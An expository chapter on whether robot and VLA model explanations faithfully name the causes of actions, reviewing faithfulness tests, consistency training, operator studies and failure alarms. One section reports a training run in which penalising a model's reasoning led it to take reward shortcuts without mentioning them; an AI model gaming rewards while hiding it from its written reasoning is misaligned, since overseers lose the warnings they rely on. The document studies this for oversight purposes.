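A rule-based robot can record which branch it took and which facts it used, so operators can identify the symbolic cause of a decision however large the program is. The record doesn't show whether the facts were true, why the rule exists or why the arm moved as it did, unless engineers separately add evidence for the facts, the derivation of the rule and an explanation of the motion.

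There is much less evidence that operators who can read the rules can also predict what the robot will do. Lage and colleagues varied the length of the rules, but only up to about ten lines and without a robot. Siu and colleagues used a robot task, but they kept the specifications short and asked participants about all possible plans.

A better experiment would keep the bowl task fixed and vary only the rule base, with versions of 10, 100 and 1,000 rules. All the versions should produce the same behaviour in the test scenes, so that the larger ones are harder to read but the robot is no harder to predict. One group of operators would study the rules as a flat list, another would study them as a behaviour tree, and a third would only watch videos of the robot. Everyone would then see new scenes, including some with perception errors, and have a few seconds to predict the arm's next action.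 The quantity to measure is the gain over watching:

$$G(n) = P_{\text{rules}}(n) - P_{\text{video}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of correct predictions and $n$ is the number of rules. If $G$ falls to zero for the flat list but stays high for the tree, then hierarchy keeps large rule sets understandable. If it falls to zero for both, then reading the rules of a large rule-based robot would help operators predict its next action no more than watching it would.

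## Whether an explanation names what caused the action

When a robot writes out its reasoning before it moves, the network may or may not use that text to compute the movement. Either way, the operator of the bowl arm could read "A cup is in the way" and see the arm stop.

### Functional and faithful reasoning

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call a robot's written reasoning functional if it improves the robot's performance, and faithful if the robot uses it to compute its action. ECoT's higher success rates showed that its reasoning was functional. They did not show whether it was faithful, because learning to write about objects and positions could improve a network's internal representations even if the part that moves the arm did not use the text.

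Their example is a self-driving car whose text has three parts: a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification ($z_2$) and a decision ($z_3$), such as "keep lane" or "turn right". The model then outputs a path, $a$. As with ECoT, each part can normally depend on the camera images $o$ and on everything written so far:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z_1 \mid o)\ \pi(z_2 \mid z_1, o)\ \pi(z_3 \mid z_1, z_2, o)\ \pi(a \mid z_1, z_2, z_3, o)$$

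In a faithful model, each part depends only on the one before it:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\ p(z_2 \mid z_1)\ p(z_3 \mid z_2)\ p(a \mid z_3)$$

The images appear only once in the second formula, so they can influence the path only through the text. An experimenter can test for this by overwriting part of the text. Suppose the model has written "keep lane" and the experimenter changes it to "turn right". A faithful model must then satisfy

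$$p\big(a \mid \mathrm{do}(z_3 = \text{turn right}),\, o,\, z_1,\, z_2\big) = p(a \mid z_3 = \text{turn right})$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value instead of letting the model produce it. The path must turn right, however clearly the images call for staying in lane. If the car keeps to its lane, information from the images must be reaching the path by some route other than the text.

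Taken literally, this standard is too strict for a working car. "Turn right" doesn't specify how sharply the road bends, so a car that computed its path from those words alone would soon leave the road. A more practical standard would let the text determine which manoeuvre the car makes and the images determine the exact path.

### Five consistency checks

Overwriting text during training is generally impractical, so Foutter and colleagues derive a weaker test that needs only the model's ordinary output. It makes five comparisons, each of which asks whether one item makes sense given an earlier one. Suppose the bowl arm mistakes a shadow for a cup and stops:

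| Check | In the bowl scene | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the description match the image? | "A cup stands before the plate", but it is a shadow | 0 |
| Does the justification fit the description? | "Going straight on would knock the cup over" | 1 |
| Does the decision fit the justification? | "Stop" | 1 |
| Does the movement carry out the decision? | The arm stops | 1 |
| Does the movement fit the justification? | Stopping would avoid a collision with a cup | 1 |

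The consistency score multiplies the five results:

$$\mathcal F = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v) = 0 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 0$$

Here $R(u,v)$ is 1 if $v$ is consistent with $u$ and 0 if it isn't, so a single failure makes the whole score zero. The last check catches some errors that the others miss. For example, if the justification is "pass well clear of the cup" and the decision is "go left", an arm that goes left and grazes the cup has followed the decision but not the justification.

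Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model passes all five checks if it derives each part sensibly and the judge never makes a mistake. Each part of a faithful model comes only from the one before it, so under these conditions every neighbouring pair is consistent. The justification and the movement are not neighbours, but the justification can affect the movement only through the decision, so that pair is consistent too. All five results are therefore 1, and so is their product.

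The word "sensibly" matters because an arm that did compute its stop from the word "cup" would score zero in the table, even though its text names the belief that caused the stop. The rule-based robot that dropped a bowl because it believed the bowl was on the plate would fail the same way. A mismatch between the image and the description may therefore be a perception error. Text that calls for a stop while the arm keeps moving is better evidence that the text didn't control the movement.

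A model can pass every check without being faithful. For example, a robot arm could have two separate routes from its camera. One detects a cup and writes "A cup is in the way. Stop." The other detects the cup and halts the motors. The text is accurate and matches the movement every time, so the score is always 1. But if an experimenter changes "Stop" to "Carry on", the arm still stops, because the text does not control the motors.

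Something similar happens in language models. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a simple test for it, which cuts the text off after each sentence to see whether the model's answer still changes. Fast ECoT's score applies the same idea to a robot's movements. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined about 168,000 steps at which a model's text and its internal state did not match. In 58% of them, the answer had already settled and further text barely affected it. Readers are unlikely to notice such steps, since three language models that saw only the text put 82% of the cases they inspected in a different category.

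### Training a model to be consistent

Better performance does not guarantee better reasoning. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA, on 200 scenes. One had learned only from examples, and the other had then gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning texts differed in substance and whether each matched the scene, and the researchers recorded which version's path was closer to an expert's.

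The extra training improved steering most reliably when it also improved the text. But steering also improved in cases where neither text matched the scene, and when the annotator preferred the older version's text. Some of these groups were small, and the comparison doesn't show what either version used to compute its path. It does show that engineers can't take better driving as evidence of better reasoning.

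The researchers then rewarded consistency directly. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the five checks on a large set of driving examples, after confirming on 100 of them that it agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87–95% of the time. They used its verdicts to train a smaller model, Pinocchio, which estimates the probability $c(u,v)$ that a pair is consistent. A driving model then learned from a reward of roughly this form:

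$$-\text{path error} + \sum_{(u,v)} \lambda_{u,v} \log c(u,v)$$

The weights $\lambda$ set how much each check counts. Adding logarithms has much the same effect as multiplying the five results, because one very low probability dominates the total. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the logarithms add up to −0.5, but if one falls to 0.1, the total is −2.7.

Foutter and colleagues trained the models on scenes from the United States and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Path error is the average distance from the expert's path.

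| Training | Passed all five checks | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Plus a reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Plus a reward for matching an expert's reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Plus rewards for accurate paths and Pinocchio's checks | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 points compared with training for accurate paths alone, but increased path error by about 4%. Gemini both supplied the labels for Pinocchio and evaluated the final results, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases.

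The researchers also used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model recognised the hazard and responded appropriately in 7.6% of them (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. This difference is too small to show that consistency training makes a car safer. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that even a fully consistent model could be computing its path without using the text.

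### Text that matches the action

In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala examined 300 outputs from an earlier version, Alpamayo-R1, across 100 driving scenes. The text matched the scene 42.5% of the time, and the average consistency between text and path was 48.3%. In 37.9% of the cases where the car would stop according to the text, the path continued.

A car that drives on after its model has written "stop" has not carried out the stated decision. But some of these cases could be a matter of timing, since the model might be referring to a stop beyond the end of its predicted path. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a timing mismatch in simulated driving, where Alpamayo kept writing that the car should slow down after it had already slowed to a crawl.

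Nguyen and colleagues at Uber measured how well each model's text matched its action and whether the text caused the action. Of the three models they tested, ORION matched best. By a lenient measure, its text and action agreed 74–100% of the time, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo 1.5 did worse, with agreement as low as 13% when it approached a stopped car in its lane.

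To test whether ORION's text caused its actions, researchers replaced the text and kept everything else the same. At every step of a drive on an empty road, they inserted a passage that ORION had written on an occasion when it braked. This shortened the distance that ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds by an average of 0.44 m. Shuffling the words of the passage at random, which destroyed its meaning, shortened the distance by 0.43 m, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m. ORION's text did affect its planned path, but the meaning of the text had little to do with the effect.

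Alpamayo 1.5's driving plan changed with the meaning of the inserted text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to travel in two seconds by 0.35 m, text about a car shortened it by 0.39 m, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. When the researchers kept inserting the text about a car, the vehicle had travelled 20 m less than normal after 5.9 seconds. As a control, they reinserted each model's own text, which did not change the planned paths at all.

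An operator who judged these models by how well their text matched their driving would therefore trust the wrong one. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal with a model called AutoVLA in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. When AutoVLA's text mentioned going left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. But changing the meaning of the text affected Alpamayo 1.5's path more than AutoVLA's.

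Manalu and colleagues measured that effect by subtracting the change caused by a paraphrase and comparing the remainder with the change caused by blanking out the cameras. For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the text's meaning had 14–19% of the effect of blanking out the cameras. For AutoVLA, it had at most about 10%, and deleting the text had a bigger effect than changing its meaning. AutoVLA's actions seem to depend more on having some text in that position than on its particular content.

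### Supplying correct reasoning

A robot arm's actions can also depend on the text its model writes. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, which writes a short passage of reasoning before every ten movements, on ten simulated tabletop tasks. The model succeeded 97.3% of the time with a correct instruction and 11.5% of the time with a faulty one. When the researchers kept the faulty instruction but supplied, at every step, the reasoning the model would have written with the correct instruction, success rose to 59.3%, and all ten tasks improved.

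All ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the camera image does not show which goal is the right one. When the instruction was faulty, only the supplied reasoning still contained the right goal, so the gain could not have come from the camera. But the arm still performed 38 points below its normal level, while the researchers had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. Either the instruction still affected the arm directly, or the conflict between the instruction and the reasoning itself lowered performance.

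Another experiment with the same model, DeepThinkVLA, had a very different result. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate program, TRUST, to estimate, as a model writes, how likely its text is to be correct. If the estimate is low, TRUST steers the model towards better words. It raised the accuracy of statements about whether the arm was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the success rate hardly changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3% over 1,509 episodes.

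Karnik and colleagues also replaced or removed the text in 100 episodes. The arm succeeded in 86 with its own text, 89 with correct text, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no text, and none of these differences was statistically significant. When the text described an upcoming grasp or release, the gripper moved accordingly only 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise hardly moved. Some of those grasps may still have been more than ten movements away, but that would not explain the movements in the wrong direction.

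The same program did improve Alpamayo 1.5's driving. The number of collisions fell from 46 to 32 on the 300 hardest of 888 simulated drives, and the share of correct texts rose from 75.9% to 90.0%.

### Why the results differ

| Model | How well the text matched the action | What changing the text did |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | Agreed 74–100% of the time | Shuffled words had the same effect as sensible ones |
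| AutoVLA | Went the stated way in 187 of 202 scenes | Meaning had a small effect |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Went the stated way in 59 of 121 scenes | Meaning had a weak effect on braking |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Went the stated way in 71 of 155 scenes | Meaning had a strong effect on braking |
| DeepThinkVLA | Gripper moved as stated 9.0% of the time | Large gain with a faulty instruction, none detected with a correct one |

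Some of the variation comes from the models' design. ORION compresses its text into a single planning signal, which may keep little of the meaning, while the part of Alpamayo that plans the path has access to the text itself. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in the later Alpamayo 1.5. They attribute the difference to the later version's reinforcement learning, which was meant to align text and action, but Alpamayo 1.5 also had a stronger base model and more training data.

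The link between explanation and action also depends on the kind of action. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to text about braking, but its statements about left and right did not predict where its path would end. But Manalu and colleagues judged left or right by the path's endpoint, so a small move to the left on a road that bends right could end on the right and count as a mismatch.

DeepThinkVLA's results need another explanation, because the same model gave opposite results in two experiments. Most likely, the model could get the correct answer without the text in only one of them. Karnik and colleagues gave the arm a correct instruction and a usable image, so the text had little to add, while Trinh and colleagues made the text the only source of the correct answer.

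A made-up calculation shows how one network can behave both ways. Suppose the bowl arm stops whenever

$$0.8\,I + 0.3\,T > 0.5$$

where $I$ measures how clearly the image shows a cup, from 0 to 1, and $T$ is 1 if the text mentions a cup in the way and 0 if it doesn't. With a cup in plain view, $I = 1$, and the total is 1.1 with the text and 0.8 without it. The arm stops either way, and an experimenter would conclude that the text does nothing. With a half-hidden cup, $I = 0.4$, and the total is 0.62 with the text and 0.32 without it. Now the text decides whether the arm stops, although nothing in the network has changed.

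Nguyen and colleagues found that the text Alpamayo 1.5 produced had less influence when the image was more striking. They tested the model in a simulator unlike its training data, so its vision was probably weaker than usual, and they regard their measurements as upper limits. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that task difficulty affects whether a language model's written reasoning plays a causal role. Faithfulness therefore depends partly on the situation, and results from easy scenes may not hold in difficult ones, where operators most need an explanation.

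### Checking the action against the plan

Engineers don't have to rely on the network to follow its own text. They can check each movement against the text before the robot carries it out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, built a system called SEAL that does this for a version of π0 trained to write plans:

1. The model writes its next step, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It proposes ten different sequences of movements for that step.
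3. A simulator predicts how the scene would look after each one.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted scene with the written step.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The model needed this help because its plans were better than its movements. On familiar tasks in one of the tests, every plan was correct, and most failures came from movements that didn't follow the plan. With SEAL, the robot succeeded on 94–97% of familiar tasks. When the researchers changed the background and camera angle, it succeeded only 45% of the time, which was over 17% better than the next-best method.

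With SEAL, the plan also helps to determine what the arm does, even if it has no effect on the network, because the check rejects sequences that do not match it. If the plan is "pick up the soup", for example, the check rejects a sequence that picks up the cream cheese. The check does not cover the reasons behind the plan. If the model had added "because the soup is closer", SEAL would not have tested whether distance affected the choice.

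The check can choose only from what the network proposes. If each sequence independently has a probability $p$ of carrying out the plan, the chance that at least one of ten does is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{10}$$

For $p = 0.2$ this is 89%, but for $p = 0.01$ it is 10%. An engineer could have the robot stop and call its operator when every sequence fails. The explanation "I couldn't find a way to do what I planned" would then be accurate.

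Wu and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, where a copy of the environment could predict the result of each sequence. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and errors in either could lead the robot to make a bad movement. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, especially about small details of how the gripper touches an object. Checking ten sequences took 347 milliseconds, which is fast enough to do before a new step but too slow to protect a hand that suddenly enters the arm's path.

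### Penalising what a model writes

Engineers can reward a model for consistent text, but results from Google suggest that penalising it for text that reveals bad behaviour can hide the behaviour without removing it. Google analysed shortcuts, or ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended, in a small training run separate from any production model. The training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning.

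Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) showing that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions rose in proportion to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run, once the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

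The same could happen to a robot. Suppose engineers penalise the bowl arm whenever it writes "I can squeeze past the cup". The arm can avoid the penalty by going round the cup, or by squeezing past it and writing something else. If it learns the second, the operator loses a warning and the cup is in as much danger as before.

Pinocchio's reward is less exposed to this problem because it compares the text with the scene and the movement. An arm that generated the text "keep well clear" while squeezing past the cup would fail. But a model can also become more consistent by changing its text to fit a movement it has already selected, which would make the text a better description of the movement without making it the cause. An engineer who trains on consistency therefore needs to measure faithfulness separately, for example by overwriting the text, and to keep that measurement out of the reward.

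### What each kind of explanation guarantees

The explanations covered so far differ in how much of their link to the action is built into the robot's design and how much someone has to test.

| Explanation | What its design guarantees | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and plans that the robot executes | The named rule or step led to the action | Whether the facts it relied on were true |
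| Concept layer | The decision depended only on the values of the concept units | Whether each unit responds to what its name suggests |
| Probe | Nothing about the cause | Whether the robot uses the fact that the probe reads |
| Surrogate rules | Nothing about the cause | Whether the rules match the robot in new situations, and for the same reasons |
| Written reasoning | The text was available when the model computed the action | Whether its meaning changed the action |
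| Written plan with a run-time check | The robot carried out only movements that passed the check | Whether the check is accurate, and whether the stated reasons are true |

Explicit rules give the strongest guarantee that an explanation names what caused the action, but only for the part of the robot that runs on rules. For written reasoning, the guarantee covers only the text the model had as input when it produced the action, which with Fast ECoT is not the newest text on the screen.

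### Testing a particular robot

An engineer who wants to know whether the bowl arm's text is faithful can vary the scene and the text separately. Suppose the engineer runs the arm many times in each of four conditions, with these made-up results:

| Scene | Text given to the arm | Runs in which the arm stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Cup in the way | "A cup is in the way" | 95% |
| Cup in the way | "The path is clear" | 80% |
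| No cup | "A cup is in the way" | 60% |
| No cup | "The path is clear" | 5% |

Normally the text is accurate, so the arm stops 95% of the time when there is a cup and 5% of the time when there isn't. The difference of 90 points has two parts:

$$\underbrace{95 - 5}_{90} = \underbrace{(95 - 80)}_{15,\ \text{through the text}} + \underbrace{(80 - 5)}_{75,\ \text{past the text}}$$

When a cup is in view, changing the text makes a difference of only 15 points, and most of the cup's influence bypasses the text. The reasoning is therefore largely unfaithful by Foutter and colleagues' definition. The sentence "A cup is in the way" still names the right cause, because the cup makes the arm stop. With no cup, however, the text makes a difference of 55 points, so a mistaken sentence could often halt the arm for no reason. Testing only one of the two scenes would be misleading.

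The engineer also needs controls. Reinserting the arm's own text should leave the movement unchanged, as it did for Nguyen and colleagues. Trinh and colleagues checked this at only one moment, so the direction of their 47.8-point gain is more certain than its exact size. Replacing the text with a paraphrase tests how much the wording matters, and replacing it with neutral filler tests how much the arm depends on having any text at all. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of a language model's reasoning was enough to change its behaviour, so tests without this control greatly overestimated how much the content mattered.

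Small effects take many runs to detect. The engineer would need about 75 runs in each condition to reliably distinguish 95% from 80%. Some of these runs would be risky with a real cup in the arm's path, so the engineer could compute the arm's response to "The path is clear" without moving the arm, or use a simulator first. The test also has to include the situations that matter most to the operator, such as a half-hidden cup, a slipping bowl or a hand, because the text may control the arm in some of them but not others.

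## Whether explanations help operators

Even an accurate explanation of every movement might not help an operator supervise a robot better. The explanation may arrive too late, take too long to read, or describe something the operator has already noticed. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give them to people and measure what those people then do.

### Opening medicine bottles

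Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, compared symbolic and neural explanations from the same robot. They chose medicine bottles with safety caps because a video doesn't show the force that unlocks the cap. People wearing a glove with 26 force sensors gave 64 demonstrations on three bottles. One had no lock, one had a push-and-twist cap, and one had a pinch-and-twist cap.

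The researchers used these demonstrations to build two planners for a Baxter robot. The symbolic planner is a grammar in which actions such as "grasp", "push" and "twist" are the words and a complete attempt is a sentence. It assigns a probability to each possible next action based on the actions so far. The haptic (touch-based) planner is a neural network that converts the forces on the robot's gripper into an estimate of the equivalent state of a human hand, and predicts what the demonstrator would have done next.

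A third planner combines the two:

$$a^*_{t+1} = \arg\max_{a}\ p(a \mid a_{0:t},\ f_t,\ G)$$

Here $a_{0:t}$ is the list of actions so far, $f_t$ the forces on the gripper and $G$ the grammar. Suppose the robot has just grasped a cap. The grammar gives "push" a probability of 0.6 and "pinch" 0.4, while the network gives them 0.2 and 0.7 (made-up values). Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.12 for "push" and 0.28 for "pinch", so the robot pinches. The actual algorithm compares whole sequences of actions this way.

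The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times, and two of the bottles were new to it. The combined planner did best on every bottle, and its overall advantage over each planner alone was statistically significant. The symbolic and haptic planners did not differ significantly overall. The haptic planner did better on the pinch-and-twist cap, where touch matters most. It did much worse on the new bottles, whose caps produced different forces, while the symbolic planner did about as well on them as on similar familiar ones.

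### What students learned from the displays

Edmonds and colleagues then showed videos of the robot to 150 students in five groups. Every group watched the same two attempts at one bottle, a success and a failure. One group got no explanation. The symbolic group also saw the robot's plan unfold action by action, and the haptic group saw a picture of the gripper that turned from green to red as the force increased. A fourth group saw both displays. The fifth read a short summary after each video of why the robot had succeeded or failed.

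The students rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted, step by step, which of eight actions would come next. The *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) give the averages:

| Explanation | Trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
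| Haptic display | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Symbolic display | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Both displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Compared with no explanation, the symbolic display significantly raised both trust and prediction accuracy, with or without the haptic display. The haptic display alone did not significantly raise either. The text summary raised prediction accuracy but not trust.

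Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the component that explains best need not be the one that performs best. Touch was important for opening the hardest cap, but adding the haptic display to the symbolic one improved prediction by only 0.3 percentage points. They recommend that engineers combine components that people can follow with components that perform well, as their own best planner did.

The prediction test suited the symbolic display, however, because students had to name the next action and that display had shown them a list of named actions. If the researchers had asked how hard the robot would squeeze, the haptic display might have done better. The researchers suggest that the symbolic display beat the text on trust partly because it ran in real time. But the text was also less detailed, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and content.

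The students also had no control over the robot. An operator has to predict the robot's next action and decide whether to intervene.

### Diagnosing a failure

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, asked people to work out why a simulated robot had failed and how to fix the problem. The robot, a Fetch, tries to carry an object such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter, but stops for one of six reasons. Seventy non-experts, recruited online, first diagnosed six failures without explanations. They then diagnosed twelve more. Most participants now received one of four types of explanation, while the rest still received none.

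The shortest explanations named only the failed action, as in "Robot could not find the object." Others added the reason (something was hiding the object), the last completed action (the robot had finished scanning), or both. People diagnosed faults significantly better when the explanation included a reason than when they got no explanation or only the failed action. Explanations with both additions helped most overall, and were especially valuable when the fault was in the robot's hardware or software, where people couldn't see it. The benefits were weaker when people had to choose a remedy.

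Thielstrom and colleagues also found that to choose the right remedy, people need to know why a robot failed. If a robot arm moving a bowl reported only "I can't reach the plate," the operator would have to search for the obstacle. The operator would know what to move if the message were "I picked up the bowl, but a cup is blocking the way to the plate."

In a second study, Das and colleagues trained a neural network to write such explanations from the robot's recorded state. It learned from failures in the kitchen, and across ten trained versions it gave the right explanation for 82% of failures in an unfamiliar office. A common error was confusing an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others. Someone who believed the wrong explanation might move the object nearer instead of clearing space around it.

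Even so, the participants who read the network's explanations did about as well as those who read hand-written ones. With only 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference. The researchers also picked whichever of the ten versions scored best on the office failures, so the participants probably saw fewer errors than the 82% suggests. The reported scores combine the failures that the network explained correctly with the ones it got wrong, so they don't show whether anyone noticed a wrong explanation.

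### Explanations during shared work

Das and colleagues' participants only had to diagnose the robot. An operator often has other work, and reading explanations takes attention away from it. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied this problem in the video game Minecraft, where a person worked with an AI partner to build a house from 89 pieces. Both could collect materials, but only the person could build.

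The partner chose its actions with small decision trees, each with two levels of conditions and four possible outcomes. A panel could therefore show the exact rule in use and highlight the branch the partner had taken. Few working robots could provide an explanation this short and faithful.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games and answered questions every two minutes. They watched one game with the tree, one with a short phrase about the partner's current decision, and one with neither. The explanations helped people answer the harder questions, about how the partner made decisions and what it would do next. They made no difference to how well people reported what was happening, which people could already see on the screen.

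In the second experiment, people did the building themselves. Explanations helped novices perform better, although the more detailed ones could overload them. Experts performed worse with explanations. Paleja and colleagues conclude that paying attention to the explanations hurt experts' performance more than the better understanding helped it.

An explanation can therefore improve someone's mental model and still slow down their work. The best display for an experienced operator might show an explanation only when the arm stops. A novice still learning how the arm behaves might benefit from seeing the plan throughout. Neither experiment compared these two timings directly.

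These participants were also not professional operators, unlike CW-Net's test drivers. CW-Net's display led one driver to switch on self-driving at lower speeds near a cyclist. This is closer to real supervision, but it is only one case, and no similar driver was tested without the display for comparison.

### Trust and calibrated trust

In Edmonds and colleagues' study, all the students watched the same robot succeed once and fail once, but the groups' average trust ranged from 70.1 to 82.6. The displays changed how much the students trusted the robot without changing how often it opened the bottle. If the ratings are read as estimates of the robot's chance of success, at most one of those averages can be exactly right.

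An operator needs calibrated trust, which is high when the robot is about to do the right thing and low when it isn't. Suppose the bowl arm proposes 100 movements, 50 right and 50 wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects each one. The table uses made-up numbers to compare two explanations with no explanation.

| Explanation | Right movements accepted | Wrong movements accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
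|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Persuasive | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Informative | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation makes the operator accept ten more right movements and ten more wrong ones, so trust rises but the number of correct decisions stays at 60. The informative explanation leaves total acceptance at 50 but adds 20 correct decisions. If a study measured only average trust, the persuasive explanation would look better and the informative one would appear to have no benefit.

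Most robots are right more than half the time, which makes persuasive explanations look more helpful than they are. If 95 of the 100 movements are right and the operator accepts the same proportions as before, the persuasive explanation raises the number of correct decisions from 60 to 78. But the operator could get the same gain by accepting more movements without reading the explanations. The number of wrong movements accepted also rises from two to three, and one of those might hit someone's hand.

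Fluent but wrong explanations are likely to be persuasive. A language model can write an equally smooth sentence for a right movement and a wrong one, and a robot's written reasoning may have little influence on what it does. Ehsan and colleagues' participants preferred the robot that gave made-up reasons to robots that gave none. Winfield and colleagues also describe an example of explanations that made people over-confident. To measure this danger in robots, researchers would have to include wrong movements with convincing explanations and count how often people stop them.

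How well operators predict a robot's behaviour is a better measure of whether explanations help than how much they trust it, but predicting well is not the same as supervising well. An operator who correctly predicts that the arm will drop the bowl has good reason to trust it less. Edmonds and colleagues nevertheless treat correct predictions as a sign of trust, reasoning that people trust a machine whose behaviour they can anticipate.

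### The case for warnings instead of reasons

Sceptics conclude from these results that operators can supervise a robot arm without being told the reasons for its actions. In their view, an operator needs to know what the arm will do next, get a warning when it is likely to fail, and have a control that stops it. Reasons take time to read, can be false and can persuade people to accept mistakes.

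Predictions and warnings are also easier to check than explanations. If a robot predicts that it will release the bowl next, the operator finds out within seconds whether it does. If it reports a 90% chance of success, an engineer can count how many such attempts succeed. But if it gives "A cup is in the way" as the reason for a stop, checking whether the cup caused the stop takes a controlled experiment that few operators could run.

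Some new models already produce this information. Along with each run of 30 movements, the VLA in *LM-X* (2026) outputs its progress through the task, the next event and its uncertainty. An operator could learn from this that the arm is about to release the bowl and that the model's uncertainty is rising, but not why.

A robot at the Technical University of Munich goes further and stops when it is unsure. The robot, which runs a VLA, keeps checking whether it can handle its current task, according to *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), a November report from the science news service idw. When it stops, a person works through the unfamiliar movement with it, and the researchers retrain it on that situation. Ralf Römer, who leads the work with Angela Schoellig, said that choosing training situations this way can reduce the amount of training by up to 20%.

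Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, describe a way to detect such uncertainty. It applies to VLAs that start from random numbers and adjust them in small steps until they form a movement. At each step, the network computes a velocity, which is the direction and size of the next adjustment. The researchers train two copies of the network on the same data in different orders, and measure how far their velocities differ:

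$$u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1} \frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\ \big\lVert v^{(1)}(x_\ell) - v^{(2)}(x_\ell) \big\rVert^2$$

$N$ is the number of steps, $x_\ell$ is the partly formed movement at step $\ell$, and $s_\ell$ is the fraction of the process completed. Disagreement near the end counts more, because the weight rises from 1 halfway through the process to 9 at 90% completion. The full score averages this over several random starting points and over the choice of which copy's movement is used for the comparison.

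The copies of the network tend to agree where they had many training examples and to differ where they had few. Comparing them is more useful than checking whether one network proposes varied movements. If an arm can pass a cup on either side, a network may propose both routes even when it has learned the task well. Two good copies would propose the same pair of routes, so the disagreement score would stay low.

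The team tested the score as a failure alarm in simulation and on a physical arm, where one task was to put a bowl on a plate. They set the threshold using only successful runs, 20 per task in simulation and 10 on the real arm. The alarm's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 72%, compared with 64% for the best alternative method. It stayed silent in 81% of successful runs, which implies it caught about 63% of failures. The second copy added 89 milliseconds to each decision. Four copies raised accuracy on the real arm from 73% to 78% but added 251 milliseconds.

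### What a guarantee covers

Sceptics can also point to mathematical guarantees, which no explanation in words can offer. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, proved one for FIPER, an earlier alarm from the same laboratory. FIPER warns of failure only when the camera images are unfamiliar and the proposed movements are also scattered. For a successful run under familiar conditions,

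$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \delta$$

where the engineer chooses $\delta$, for example 5%.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. Limiting missed failures would require examples of failure, which the researchers avoided because producing them can endanger the robot and its surroundings. With one type of threshold that the guarantee covers, FIPER caught 72% of failures and gave false alarms in 16% of successful runs. That false alarm rate exceeded the chosen limits of 1–10%, probably because some of the successful runs took place in unfamiliar scenes. A more sensitive threshold, which the guarantee doesn't cover, caught 91% of failures but raised the false alarm rate to 35%.

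A guarantee can also stop holding as a robot learns. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the robot acts alone when its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise asks an expert, and its memory grows as it works. After each update, the limit on the risk of failure holds only if engineers reset the threshold using new test runs. The Munich robot, which learns from every stop, would probably need similar checks.

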